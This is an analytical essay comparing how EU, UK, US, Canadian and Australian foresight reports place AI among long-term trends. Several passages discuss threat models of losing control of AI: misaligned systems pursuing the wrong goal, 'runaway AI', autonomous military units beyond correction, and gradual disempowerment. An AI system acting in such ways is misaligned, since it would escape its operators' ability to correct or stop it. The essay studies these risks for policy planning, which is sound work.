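The European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025) is about resilience, the EU's capacity to withstand crises and improve because of them. The Commission identifies three long-term global developments: growing threats to security, the erosion of the international order, and damage to climate and nature. It puts AI in the next part, among challenges specific to the EU. The table of contents still lists AI under technology, as ESPAS did.

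The description underneath is much broader. The Commission calls AI a "general-purpose technology", the economists' term for an invention that, like electricity, changes most of the economy. It expects AI to affect "every domain of human activity", including science, manufacturing, healthcare, energy supply and productivity. It calls AI a "force multiplier" because AI can give many people capabilities that only governments or experts used to have, including advanced biological weapons and cyberattacks. For that claim it cites an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who knows the technology well but has a commercial interest in AI being seen as important.

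The Commission is most definite about AI's effect on democracy. It writes that manipulation campaigns using AI-generated fake news can already weaken governments, destabilise markets or influence elections, and it points to disinformation during recent elections in some member states. This claim is about the present, so evidence could test it. In a box, the Commission also imagines language models that steer people's political behaviour using data on their brain activity collected by wearable devices, which would require several technologies to work together.

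The Commission goes no further than ESPAS on work and ageing. It repeats the figure of 17 million fewer people of working age and warns of the strain on the labour market. Elsewhere it warns that AI will disrupt the labour market and recommends large-scale retraining. It then advises the EU to prepare for upheavals caused by geopolitics, the green transition, technology and demography together, without indicating which of these will create a shortage of workers and which a surplus. The Commission gives energy slightly more attention than before. It expects AI to help optimise energy supplies, and mentions in one parenthesis a possible trade-off between new digital technologies and energy consumption.

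The Commission describes loss of control more precisely than ESPAS does. It recommends that the EU assess and mitigate systemic risks of "misuse, malfunction or misalignment" in the most advanced AI models. These terms distinguish three causes of harm that the phrase "taking over" does not: people with bad intentions, systems that break, and systems that work well towards the wrong goal. The Commission also names a response, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it presents as a de facto standard for the safety and security of advanced AI.

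Two of the earlier gaps remain. The Commission does not explain how a misaligned model would cause harm, and it gives no date. It mentions superintelligence once, in a list of "controversial technologies" that also includes human augmentation, ocean exploration and solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet). It asks for a precautionary approach to all of them, with international governance. It does not define superintelligence, but it gives solar geoengineering a separate box that explains how the technology works, who might test it and which rules are missing.

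The Commission also wants Europe to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and to build large computing centres it calls AI Gigafactories. This may conflict with its aim for Europe to lead the world in AI safety. The Commission acknowledges that the EU's approach to data and regulation can hinder innovation, but it does not discuss what Europe should do if developers can catch up with American and Chinese rivals only by taking less care. It could have explored that question in a scenario, but it provides none, despite calling for "urgent reflection on various scenarios, including the extremes" for AI.

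It describes the 2025 report as transitional. It says that reports from 2026 will draw on a fuller process that explores alternative futures, and that the 2026 edition will be about the future of the EU in a changing world. The Commission announced that edition on 11 December 2025 and invited comments until 22 January 2026. In February 2026, Europalov, a Norwegian website that tracks EU legislation, still listed it as in preparation on its page *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*.

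### The Joint Research Centre and a separate report on AI

The Joint Research Centre maintains an online collection of megatrends, the Megatrends Hub. It lists AI under "accelerating technological change and hyperconnectivity", not as a separate megatrend. The Commission's 2021 foresight report used a similar label for one of its trends, "digital hyperconnectivity and technological transformations", according to *Strategic Foresight Report*, a summary by the Spanish bank Santander.

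The label implies that AI is a result of connectivity, so it makes sense to classify AI under that trend. Noonan and colleagues explain the link. They cite a projection that the number of connected devices will grow from 30.4 billion in 2020 to 200 billion in 2030, and they argue that more devices produce more data, which speeds up the development of generative AI.

The Centre's more recent work treats AI mostly as a tool. In September 2026 it published a study of how the EU could cope with disasters by 2040, when climate hazards, security threats and structural weaknesses might together overwhelm emergency services. According to The Brussels Times' *EU warned on disaster resilience gaps as 2040 risks could overwhelm systems*, the study lists 12 emerging technologies that could help, including autonomous tools that use AI, and names AI-assisted drone detection as one of the most promising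 combinations. The study also warns that investors should consider how to govern tools with both civilian and military uses, especially AI, so the concern is again how people might use it.

The EU's scenarios about AI itself are in a separate, AI-specific report, *The futures of artificial intelligence*, which the Publications Office issued in May 2026 as the final part of a series on what AI means for European research and innovation. The 42-page report presents three scenarios built around deep uncertainty about how AI will develop. Its three priorities are to act under uncertainty, to become more competitive by adopting AI more widely, and to shape a distinct European path. The problem it starts from is that European firms adopt AI unevenly, held back by fragmented markets, limited access to data, and shortages of skills and investment. The danger there is slow adoption, whereas someone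 worried about gradual disempowerment would want to know what happens if adoption succeeds.

### Use in EU policy

In its first Strategic Foresight Report, published in 2020, the Commission promised to bring foresight into every policy area. The news site EU Reporter gave the Commission's communication on critical raw materials as an early example. Foresight suits this subject because a mine takes many years to open, and a government has to guess what industry will need by then. But the example concerns lithium and cobalt more than AI, and it shows only that officials used foresight methods, not that a trend report changed their minds.

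The European Commission's 2025 report contains the clearest documented use of the 2024 ESPAS report. The Commission consulted the other institutions through ESPAS and took the material for its boxes, including the one on brain data and language models, from the network's horizon scanning. Its report also cites the ESPAS report three times, on the fall in the working-age population, population growth in Africa and disparities between regions, but never on AI. For AI, the Commission drew on the World Health Organization, the International Energy Agency, Amodei's essay and a paper on labour shocks by the Centre for Future Generations. If ESPAS influenced the Commission's thinking on AI, it seems to have done so through its horizon scanning.

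In the foreword to the 2024 report, ESPAS chair Stephen Quest makes the more modest claim that the network had a "nudge" effect, encouraging the institutions to build up their own foresight teams. This is plausible, since the Commission now has its own annual foresight report, but it concerns how the institutions work and leaves open whether the network influences their decisions.

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which belongs to the network and represents employers, trade unions and other groups, responded to the 2025 report with a formal opinion. The EESC's *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* calls for a permanent channel through which the committee could feed early signs of change into the Commission's work. It also calls for a joint foresight exercise to develop strategic visions that all EU institutions would embrace. ESPAS already brings those institutions together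 to describe trends, so the request suggests that this work has not led them to agree on how to respond.

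## How does the UK's Global Strategic Trends programme place AI among its drivers of change?

The UK Ministry of Defence places AI within technology, one of its six drivers of change, and traces AI's effects on work, inequality and war. It connects trends more fully than ESPAS does. However, its five scenarios for 2055 depend on who holds global power and how far they cooperate, and none mentions AI by name.

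### The programme and the 2025 update

The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the ministry's think tank, has run the programme for over 20 years. For the seventh edition, *GST 7* (2024), its Futures Team produced more than 60 research papers, held meetings in person or online in 40 countries, and consulted over 10,000 people. The team included officers and civilians from Australia, Brazil, Finland, Germany and Sweden. It also used AI for a literature review and tried out large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and staff always checked the results.

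The team first studied nine regions and five "shared spaces" (the Arctic, the Antarctic, the oceans, space and cyberspace), then looked for patterns across them in society, the economy and the environment. Starting with regions suits ageing or drought, which researchers can observe region by region. It probably suits AI less well, because a few companies develop the most capable systems and can release them in most regions at once.

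The report's September 2024 text still seems to be current, although the "last updated" date on its web page changed in September 2025. The Ministry of Defence logged that update as "FOE 35 removed", referring to *Future Operating Environment 2035*, an older companion document. The ministry's index page for the series, *Global Strategic Trends Programme* (2013), has the same entry for the same day. Neither log includes a change to the report itself. In March 2026, the ministry added a link to the older document's successor.

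### One driver and its neighbours

The six drivers are competition for global power, population change, climate change and environmental damage, technology and connectivity, the transformation of the economy and energy supply, and inequality and the strain it puts on governments. AI belongs to the technology driver. Three of the 22 trends match that driver: societies will depend more on automation and AI, states and companies will compete harder for a technological edge, and digital connectivity and the value of data will grow.

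*GST 7* gives two slightly different accounts of AI's place among the drivers of change. On page 12, AI is one of several technologies whose exponential growth will affect "virtually every area of human endeavour and lifestyle". On page 24, sensors, data, storage, processing power and connectivity come first, and advanced data analytics then extends the use of automation and AI. The second account treats AI as a product of better data, much as the Joint Research Centre does in its list of megatrends. It explains why AI spreads but omits how AI could in turn speed up technological change, for example by helping engineers design better chips.

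The team mentions AI under only one of the other five drivers, economic transformation, where it expects "artificial intelligence-driven automation" to change industries, resource needs and supply chains. The shorter account of the drivers in the Ministry of Defence's 48-page summary omits this phrase and mentions AI only under technology.

Global Strategic Trends mentions AI in many more places when it turns from the drivers to particular subjects. In healthcare, it predicts that new kinds of computer chip will let AI produce personalised diagnoses quickly. It also warns of unintended bias and gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Some systems for reading chest X-rays rated patients as more seriously ill if they had been lying down for the scan, because the severe cases in the training data came from patients lying down.

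The programme expects digital technology to make the state more efficient and better able to monitor and control the population. It also expects companies to keep their lead in developing disruptive technologies, which may let them shape the rules for using those technologies. On page 39, it mentions AI regulation as one of the global issues on which Britain and France could take a leading role and so keep some of their influence.

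Global Strategic Trends links AI less closely to the environment. It says on page 20 that digital technology may help countries limit climate change and adapt to it, while the technology's growing infrastructure adds to the causes. It projects that world demand for energy and resources will double by 2055. Its discussion of electricity storage on page 392 links rising demand to mobile devices and electric vehicles but does not mention AI.

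### Three chains of cause and effect

The team used cross-impact analysis to compare its 22 trends, which form 231 pairs. The published diagram arranges the trends in a circle, with thick lines between them for high influence and thin lines for medium influence. According to a note, almost all the trends influence one another to some degree. The key has no symbol for whether one trend strengthens or weakens another, so a reader who wants to know whether ageing speeds up or slows down automation has to combine passages from different chapters.

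Global Strategic Trends describes two routes from technological change to unrest. In the first, AI-driven automation and new methods such as 3D printing transform industries at a speed that strains people's ability to adapt. Where they fail to adapt, grievances and tensions may follow. Page 392 adds that rapid automation "may lead to widespread unemployment in some countries", which could cause instability. In the second route, on page 25, technology changes the economy, wealth becomes more concentrated and inequality rises. People also become more aware of the inequality, and unrest may follow if governments do not address it. Both routes lead to the sixth driver, pressure on governance.

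If several countries automated quickly and kept their people in work, the unemployment link in this chain would look weak. But Global Strategic Trends gives no figures or dates and refers to "some countries", which makes the claim hard to refute.

Where ageing leaves a country short of workers, automation need not cause unemployment, because machines may fill vacancies instead of replacing staff. Global Strategic Trends says on page 15 that East Asia may turn to automation to compensate for an ageing and shrinking population, a connection that ESPAS did not make. Its summary for Europe, two pages later, also describes an ageing population and a shrinking workforce, but does not mention automation as a response.

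In the third chain, states and companies compete for access to technology and control over it as it becomes more important to economies and societies. The team lists AI first among its examples of fields at the forefront of this competition, before robotics, quantum computing and bioengineering (p. 48). States then use protectionism and trade restrictions to gain an advantage. However, the team predicts that these restrictions will also strengthen research in the targeted countries and help them find new partners, which may improve their economies (p. 49).

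Global Strategic Trends ends the chain there, but a stronger rival gives a government a reason to add restrictions, which would close a reinforcing loop. It describes a similar response in military affairs, where it expects growing Chinese capabilities, particularly in missiles, to drive the United States and other powers to invest in countermeasures. If the loop also holds for AI, export controls on AI chips could slow a rival for a few years and then leave it with its own chip industry. The chain gives only the direction of each effect, so a government couldn't use it to tell which is larger.

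### Five scenarios about world order

The scenarios start from a two-by-two matrix that the ministry made for the sixth edition. One axis runs from states holding most of the power to power having spread to companies, large cities and criminal groups. The other runs from cooperation to competition. The four quadrants are called multilateralism, multipolarity, network of actors and fragmentation. Because the real world will always mix the four and can move between them, the seventh edition adds five pathways. Each has a short story and a list of watchpoints, which are signs that the world may be heading that way.

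| Pathway | What happens | Where technology comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Existential threats drive a new multilateral accommodation | Climate disruption, a pandemic and organised crime push states to work together | One watchpoint is a global agreement on regulating technology and sharing knowledge |
| The current system endures in a multipolar world | A resurgent United States and its partners preserve existing institutions, and there is no major war | Other countries' desire for shared technology helps to keep the system attractive |
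| Changing spheres of influence | China builds a Eurasian bloc that grows into a new world order | China leads in setting technology standards |
| Competition and decoupling leads to conflict and a deglobalised world | Trade wars and rivalry escalate into a devastating regional war | New weapons of mass effect spread |
| Incremental instability leads to a new networked order | Small crises wear states down until companies, cities and criminal groups take over some of their work | A network of companies leads on regulating technology |

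The first four pathways are based on relations between states, and the fifth on the weakness of states and who replaces them. None is based on AI, and no watchpoint concerns what AI systems can do. Technology matters mainly because someone has to write its rules. Governments do this together in the first pathway, China does it in the third and companies do it in the fifth. AI may play an indirect part in the fourth, because the team writes elsewhere that biotechnology combined with AI could provide new means of "immense destruction".

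Suppose a naval planner has to decide how many crewed ships to order for service until 2055. The pathways help her think about whom the navy might face and which allies it would have, but they don't help her judge whether AI will be able to run a warship without a crew. For that she would need AI-specific scenarios, but the Government Office for Science's focus on the years to 2030.

Global Strategic Trends recognises that technology is uncertain. Its "big questions" on page 31 include whether computer chips will keep improving at their historical rate and whether new technology will fundamentally change how people think and behave. It suggests that how people and states adapt may matter more than the technical uncertainties. That is reasonable for a report on world order, but how well states adapt depends partly on how fast they have to, and none of the five pathways specifies the speed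 of AI progress.

### Weapons, oversight and control

The risk that the team attaches to AI in the executive summary is that rules "may struggle to keep pace", with growing danger to individuals and societies (p. 22). The executive summary, the chapter on drivers and the five pathways do not mention artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) or people losing control of AI systems.

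The AI section of *GST 7* opens on page 396 with a stronger claim, listing "self-developing artificial intelligence with reasoning and interpretative skills" among the more complex advances expected by 2055. It adds that AI is "developing faster than the associated governance structures or ethical and regulatory controls". A system that develops itself and can reason comes close to what many researchers mean by general intelligence, and might also resist correction. In this passage, though, "controls" are laws and ethical standards. The concern is that society may fail to keep up with AI, not that an AI system may keep running when its operators tell it to stop. The source for self-developing AI is a magazine article from May 2021, eighteen months before the release of ChatGPT.

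On the same page, the team expects some groups to encourage biases in AI systems for malicious purposes, and it calls the ability to understand and regulate such biases crucial. This is misuse, whereas the X-ray error is closer to misalignment, because the software optimised for something its makers did not intend. The team treats that error as a fault in the data and suggests explainable AI as a remedy, meaning a set of techniques that show people how a system reached its answer.

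Global Strategic Trends addresses human oversight most clearly in its discussion of transport. It says better self-driving technology could remove "the need for human intervention altogether in some modes of transport" (p. 392), and that governments urgently need rules on who is liable for accidents. Such rules would settle who pays after a crash, but would not by themselves ensure that a passenger or remote operator could stop the vehicle beforehand.

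In its discussion of military power, Global Strategic Trends says that forces could "create mass through automated systems and other means" (page 51). Mass here means numbers of troops and equipment. The sentence could cover anything from unarmed supply vehicles to drones that select their own targets, and it doesn't specify whether a person would approve each attack. Global Strategic Trends also warns that space-based weapons and long-range hypersonic missiles, combined with AI-supported cyberattacks, "may make it possible to attack anyone anywhere in the world". It suggests that these dangers might lead to new efforts to agree arms control treaties, although it expects cooperation to be difficult.

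The trend closest to gradual disempowerment is that societies and economies will become "increasingly automated and artificial intelligence-dependent". A system that people depend on is hard to switch off. Global Strategic Trends applies similar reasoning to companies on page 43, where it suggests that some could become so involved in running state functions that they resemble the old East India Companies. That passage is about corporations, but much the same could happen with AI systems or the firms that supply them.

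### From global trends to the battlefield of 2040

Early findings from the seventh edition contributed to the government's Integrated Review Refresh in 2023, a year before the Ministry of Defence published them. The ministry also expected the report to be important evidence for the Strategic Defence Review, which followed in 2025. The report's most visible use is in the ministry's *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026), or FOEs 2040, which describes the conditions in which British forces might have to fight.

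FOEs 2040 keeps the six drivers but moves the horizon from 2055 to 2040. Under demography, it expects cities to use more technology partly in response to a "declining and ageing workforce", which generalises a link that the earlier report made for East Asia. It makes a larger change to the technology driver, stating on page 12 that technological developments will influence "the speed and direction of change across all drivers of change". That paragraph mentions data but not AI.

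The later report gives AI a role in military command, which the earlier report's passages on world order do not. It says on page 19 that units may rely on "AI-enabled mission command" to operate partly or fully independently when communications fail. Mission command is the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to decide how. On page 26, the report forecasts that weapons and other military systems will become "increasingly autonomous, precise, rapid and remote", and that decision cycles will shrink from minutes to seconds.

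These expectations matter for loss of control because a headquarters that cannot reach a unit also cannot correct the unit's AI system. People within the unit might still be able to correct it, but they would have only seconds to notice a mistake. The Ministry of Defence presents this kind of independence as a source of resilience, and a force does need to keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but the independence also makes errors harder to stop.

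The report recognises that automated decisions create weaknesses. It suggests that surprise in battle may come less from where troops are and more from deceiving sensors and exploiting an opponent's "automated decision loops", which would let an enemy steer the system. On page 25, it lists accountability and compliance with international humanitarian law among the legal problems that autonomous systems and AI will raise. A system that pursues the wrong goal without any enemy interference would be a further problem, and in the middle of a battle it would be difficult to tell from a system that an enemy had manipulated.

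FOEs 2040 tests its findings across the five pathways, which do not vary AI, and keeps what the pathways have in common. Features that recur in every future are "good bets", which force designers should address directly. Features that appear in many futures are "probable bets". A third group covers unlikely events with profound consequences.

This is a sensible way to find plans that work under different alliances and enemies. Global Strategic Trends describes the pathways as covering different technological advances too, but they differ mainly in who regulates technology. If all five share an assumption about AI, comparing plans across them won't show what would happen if that assumption were wrong. For example, if the expectation of more autonomous weapons holds in every pathway, it must hold even in the first, where governments agree on rules for technology and start new arms control talks.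 That may be true, but it is a bold assumption that such agreements would do so little to limit these weapons.

### AI as a chronic risk

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science produced in 2025, brings long-term trends into civil planning. A chronic risk is a lasting challenge that erodes the economy, communities, the way of life or national security. It can also make sudden emergencies more likely, as when climate change increases the chance of severe weather. The analysis covers 26 chronic risks and accompanies the National Risk Register, which covers sudden emergencies.

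It is less closely linked to the defence programme than FOEs 2040 is. The officials used "pre-existing government scenarios", which their account of the method does not name, and ran workshops where none existed. They also considered the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective for slow, systemic problems. The result combines the list format of a risk register with the several possible futures of a foresight report.

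"Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)" is one of five risks under technology and cyber security. Entries in the analysis briefly describe the present situation, possible futures, links to other risks and examples of measures against the risk. The AI entry does not cover everything that AI might affect, because cyber threats, the dominance of global technology companies, disinformation, engineering biology and skills shortages have separate entries, much as related trends do on the Cardiff list of megatrends.

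The UK government advises organisations to pick several chronic risks, at random if they have time, and write a short scenario that combines them. In the worked example on page 9, which combines three risks, criminals use AI to design ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Attacks become more frequent and more serious. Firms try to hire more people to defend their systems, but many remain exposed because there are too few skilled applicants.

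The government offers this only as an illustration, but it shows how much a scenario depends on which links a team draws. The example gives AI to the attackers but not to the firms they target, which are short of skilled staff. If the firms could also use AI to find and repair weaknesses, the shortage would matter less, but they would depend more on AI systems that few of their employees could check. The government's next step is to trace the consequences over 20 years, and a team that did so could move from a scenario about crime to one about gradual disempowerment.

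## How do the United States, Canada and other countries treat AI in their trend reports?

American intelligence analysts gave AI its own section in a 2021 report on the world of 2040 and explained step by step how AI could speed up a war. The report covers the possibility of AI escaping human control in only two words. In 2025 the US government closed the group that wrote it. Canada's foresight centre listed "AI runs wild" among its ten leading disruptions, by which it mostly meant that rules and public understanding would fail to keep up with AI. Australia's science agency treats AI as a megatrend, while a Finnish public fund treats it as part of a contest over digital power.

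### The layers of Global Trends 2040

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) is the seventh report in a series that began in 1997. The Council produces long-range analysis for the US government, and its Strategic Futures Group wrote the report to help officials draw up a national security strategy early in a president's term. The group talked to academics, African civil society organisations, business leaders in Asia and high school students in Washington. Contractors ran simulations and scenario workshops, according to the *GT 2040 Acknowledgements*. The report gives the Council's view, which is neither US policy nor the agreed position of the intelligence agencies.

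The National Intelligence Council's *Introduction* divides the analysis into three layers. The first is structural forces, which are population, the environment, the economy and technology. The council chose them because they shape much of what follows and because data allow projections with reasonable confidence. The second is emerging dynamics, or how people respond to those forces within societies, within states and between states. These are harder to project because they depend on human choices. The third is a set of scenarios that combine the forces, human choices and a few key uncertainties into five pictures of 2040.

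In a country with a shrinking workforce, the number of 60-year-olds in 2040 is close to a structural force. How the government responds, whether by raising the retirement age, admitting more migrants or buying robots, is an emerging dynamic. A scenario would add the international conditions the country faces, for instance a collapse in trade that leaves only its allies willing to sell it robots.

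This order suits ageing better than AI. The group put AI in the layer it could project with most confidence, but in that same layer it calls technological timelines uncertain. For example, a chart on page 58 runs from 1970 to 2060, starting with systems that perform one task, such as antilock brakes, spam filters and facial recognition, and ending with artificial general intelligence (AGI). A note on the chart reads "AGI emergence and capability are unclear".

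The arrival of general intelligence is therefore a critical uncertainty by the group's own account, and the group could have used it as one when building its scenarios.

### AI as a structural force

The National Intelligence Council discusses AI mainly in its *Technology* chapter. After consulting technology leaders, its analysts picked three fields that could transform societies: AI, biotechnology, and materials and manufacturing. They expect AI to benefit almost every part of life by 2040, from crop yields to personalised teaching. They also expect it to transform almost all industries, eliminating some kinds of job and creating others. Authoritarian governments are likely to use the extra data to monitor and even control their populations.

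The chapter is strongest on how AI combines with other technologies. For example, AI can interpret images from public cameras to track people and vehicles across a city. It also helps engineers design new materials and helps operators run large groups of satellites.

The American analysts write less about how AI relates to population and climate. They open the chapter by saying that technology could help with ageing, climate change and low productivity growth, but they do not return to ageing in the section on AI. In a later chapter they write that ageing societies in Europe and Asia will need to "augment their workforce", but do not name AI as a way to do it. ESPAS similarly did not connect its worries about too few workers with its worries about too few jobs. The American list of what makes AI possible includes data, computing power and fast communications, but not electricity.

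The analysts discuss the link to geopolitics in much more detail. They expect rivalry between the United States and China to drive the race for technological dominance. They also expect technologies to go from development to retirement in years rather than decades, so a country that has fallen behind may have to choose a technology before anyone fully understands the implications.

The analysts see this as an economic danger because the country could spend its money on a dead end or fall hopelessly behind. The same hurry could lead a company or an army to deploy an AI system before learning how to control it. The analysts do not draw this conclusion, although they supply most of the reasoning for it. They also observe that large technology companies already rival some states in resources and reach, and that corporate and national interests can conflict.

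### How AI could speed up a war

The National Intelligence Council's *Emerging Dynamics* begins by stating that the choices of societies and states will primarily determine the next 20 years. It describes AI as something that states choose to use and people control, with the problems coming from what people want to do with it. The council expects a first-mover advantage, in which whoever has the most advanced AI can influence what populations believe, know more than competitors and prepare better for shocks. A box on propaganda describes how a government could combine AI with data on consumer behaviour to tailor its messages, anticipate people's reactions and adjust in near real time.

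The passage on war is different. It comes closer than the rest of the chapter to a mechanism for losing control:

1. Better sensors, automation, AI and hypersonic missiles make weapons faster and more accurate.
2. Wars between states escalate faster and with less warning.
3. Leaders have less time to respond, so they face pressure to delegate some decisions or even automate them.
4. The extra speed makes it more likely that a miscalculation leads to a full-scale war that nobody intended.

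The analysts add that cheap sensors could increase the pressure to automate. By 2040, these sensors could give armed forces far more information than they can interpret, and without AI, many would struggle to turn it into options for their political leaders.

This chain of events can happen without any AI system pursuing a wrong goal. Suppose two navies patrol the same strait, and each has software that recommends when to fire at an incoming missile. As missiles get faster, officers have one minute to decide instead of four. An admiral eventually lets the software fire by itself, because a person would react too late. Each step in automation makes the ship safer from real missiles. But if one side's software mistakes an airliner for an attack and fires, the other side's software may fire back before anyone can make a phone call.

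The Council gives every link a direction, so a critic can dispute a particular one. If armed forces fielded much faster weapons and still kept people in every decision to fire, the third link would look weak. The chain could also become a reinforcing loop, because when one side automates, the other has less time and so more pressure to automate too. The UK Ministry of Defence later forecast much the same acceleration.

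The Council also explains why a treaty might not help. Governments define AI differently, much of the technology has both civilian and military uses, and the developers are often companies that work in several countries. The Council suggests that a crisis could eventually give governments a reason to agree on rules, by showing them the harm that unrestrained arms development can do. This is plausible, but the crisis would have to frighten governments without leaving them unable to negotiate.

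### Five scenarios without an AI question

The National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040* bases its scenarios on three questions, none of which is about AI: how severe global challenges become, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states prioritize.

| Scenario | The world in 2040 |
|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | The United States leads a revival of democracy, and rapid technological progress raises incomes |
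| A World Adrift | China is the leading power but does not dominate, and major powers ignore international rules |
| Competitive Coexistence | The United States and China trade heavily while competing for influence and technological dominance |
| Separate Silos | Globalisation has broken down, and the world has split into blocs that try to be self-sufficient |
| Tragedy and Mobilization | After a global food catastrophe, the EU and China lead a coalition for radical change |

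The short summaries in the National Intelligence Council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* do not name AI either. Technology matters most in the Renaissance of Democracies scenario, where partnerships between companies and democratic governments produce rapid advances. None of the summaries starts with a technical surprise and works out its political effects.

Global Trends 2040 could have included a scenario based on an AI shock. Two of its scenarios, Separate Silos and Tragedy and Mobilization, already start from severe global shocks that upset assumptions about the international system. The shock in Tragedy and Mobilization is environmental. An AI shock, for example a system that destroyed trust in electronic banking or a sudden jump in what AI can do, could have been the basis for another.

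The choice is defensible, because the group published the report 20 months before ChatGPT and scenarios about world order may stay useful for longer than a guess about AI. But an official who wanted to stress-test rules on nuclear command against very fast AI would have to write her own scenario. None of the three questions covers the most worrying AI mechanism in the report, the pressure to automate decisions in war.

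### "Runaway AI"

In the last paragraph of the technology chapter, on page 65, the analysts list "runaway AI" alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war as threats that could damage life on a global scale. They call these "anthropomorphic" risks, presumably meaning anthropogenic, or man-made. The slip also appears in the archived web version, the National Intelligence Council's *Structural Forces*.

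They describe wild cards, such as runaway AI, as events with a low probability and a high impact. They consider these events hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, but expect that early work on reducing the risks could provide some resilience.

The Council's estimate goes slightly further than ESPAS's sentence on AI "taking over", but it is still of little practical use. The Council gives the same "low" rating to nuclear war, for which the weapons exist, and to nanotechnology weapons, which are far more speculative, so the rating would not help an official divide a budget among the four risks. The Council also does not define "runaway", so readers cannot tell whether it means a system that improves itself, one that copies itself to other machines, or an automated battle that nobody can halt.

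A paragraph headed "Ethics of Autonomy", six pages earlier, is more useful to officials. The analysts expect continuing disputes, including between countries, over how much human involvement, "if any", decisions should have. They warn that it is hard to see how AI systems reach decisions, which makes bias, unexpected outcomes and deliberate misdirection more likely. "Unexpected outcomes" is broad enough to include misalignment. The analysts suggest international cooperation on trustworthy AI with transparent decision processes.

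Transparency would help an operator notice a fault, but the operator would also need a way to stop the system and enough time to do so. The Council's own account of war suggests there will be little time.

Gradual disempowerment fits the report less well than a sudden loss of control does. The report's three layers depend on separating the forces that act on people from the choices people make in response. If governments handed more of those choices to AI systems, AI would no longer be only one of the forces. The report comes close to this idea when it describes automated decisions in war, but it treats them as a military problem rather than a change in who makes the choices.

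### The closure of the Strategic Futures Group

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation of her office (ODNI) that included closing the Strategic Futures Group. ODNI wrote in a fact sheet that the group had neglected its purpose and that members of a "deep state" had used it to push a partisan agenda. According to the fact sheet, Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote an agenda contrary to all of the president's national security priorities.

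Former officials, however, told The New York Times that the report's material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, denied that the series had ever pursued a political agenda and warned that without it the country could be unprepared for threats such as climate change. QOSHE's opinion column *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* credited earlier editions with foreseeing the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration.

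Outsiders cannot judge who is right without seeing the draft. ODNI's fact sheet quotes none of it, so the only support for the charge of poor analysis is the word of the people who cancelled it. The fact sheet also fails to separate weak evidence, which would breach analytic standards, from conclusions the president dislikes, which would not. A 20-year outlook that could never contradict current priorities would be of little use to the officials who set them. The critics are inferring a motive, and one of them, Sullivan, served in the administration under which analysts would have done much of the work.

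Neither side mentioned AI in its public arguments, so the closure is poor evidence of what the administration thought of the group's views on AI.

The timing of the American series made it vulnerable to cancellation. Analysts worked for months under one administration and published early in the next, which gave new officials a fresh report but also required them to release work their predecessors had overseen. ESPAS belongs to nine institutions, so a single new appointee would find it harder to cancel its report. According to Straight Arrow News, a future administration could struggle to revive the American report because it would need a new team and a large amount of data.

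*Global Trends 2040* is at the top of ODNI's archived list of editions, and it appears to be the last one the public will see for some time. The National Intelligence Council survived the reorganisation and took over work from several other centres. The preference for shorter horizons extended beyond the report, as Gabbard also directed the intelligence agencies' research arm to address near-term gaps instead of investing in long-term concepts that might not prove relevant.

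US intelligence agencies still publish their views on AI. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which the law requires, covers threats "primarily during the next year" and puts AI beside quantum computing under "technological challenges". According to Defense One (2026), it says that China is using its talent, data and government funding to spread AI at scale at home and abroad. The assessment also warns that autonomous AI in warfare needs careful human engineering before armed forces deploy it widely. At the Senate hearing on the report, Gabbard described a data-extortion operation in August 2025 that used an AI tool against targets including governments, healthcare and emergency services.

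The warning about autonomy is more useful than one about "runaway AI" because a weapons engineer can act on it, and because it presents control as a problem for people building systems now. However, a one-year assessment is the wrong place to work out what happens to an army that has relied on such systems for 15 years and no longer trains officers to work without them.

### Canada's ranking of disruptions

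Canada's best-known recent exercise starts from disruptive events and situations instead of broad forces. Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight centre, set out 35 of them in *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024). It surveyed more than 500 people inside and outside government on how likely each disruption was, how large its impact would be and how soon it could happen. A world in which people cannot tell what is true ranked first for likelihood and impact combined. "AI runs wild" was also in the top ten, ahead of disruptions such as a civil war in the United States.

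In the description, AI develops quickly and spreads widely, society cannot keep up, and few people understand where or how others are using it. This is milder than the title, which suggests a machine that nobody can stop, and close to the Ministry of Defence's concern that rules may not keep pace. It could still lead to loss of control, because a person cannot correct a decision without knowing that an AI system made it. For instance, a patient whose name drops down a hospital waiting list might complain to a doctor who does not know that software reordered the list. In this case oversight fails because people neglect it, whereas a misaligned system might actively resist it.

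The ranking therefore does not show that Canadian officials expect AI to escape human control. Respondents may also have scored different risks, such as the spread of biased hiring software or a system that copies itself between data centres, and their answers would go into the same average.

Averaging likelihood and impact can also hide which response a disruption needs. On a five-point scale, a disruption that scores five for likelihood and two for impact has the same average as one that scores two for likelihood and five for impact. The first calls for routine regulation, while the second may call for an emergency plan, even if nobody ever uses it.

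Policy Horizons also explored some of the links between disruptions, which matter here because AI affects several of them. AI can generate fake video that makes it harder to know what is true, and it can help attackers disable critical infrastructure, another disruption in the top ten. If AI contributes to both of these as well as to "AI runs wild", the position of that entry understates how much of the list depends on AI. The Cardiff list of megatrends had the same problem.

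Canada, like Britain, has both a general report and a separate exercise on AI, though the Canadian exercise was about national security from the start. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises a workshop that the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

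### Australia and Finland

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gives AI more prominence. One of the seven megatrends in *Our Future World* (2022), "Increasingly autonomous", covers the rapid growth of AI discoveries and applications across industry. Another, "Diving into digital", is about the wider shift to a digital economy. CSIRO separates AI from connectivity, unlike the EU's Joint Research Centre.

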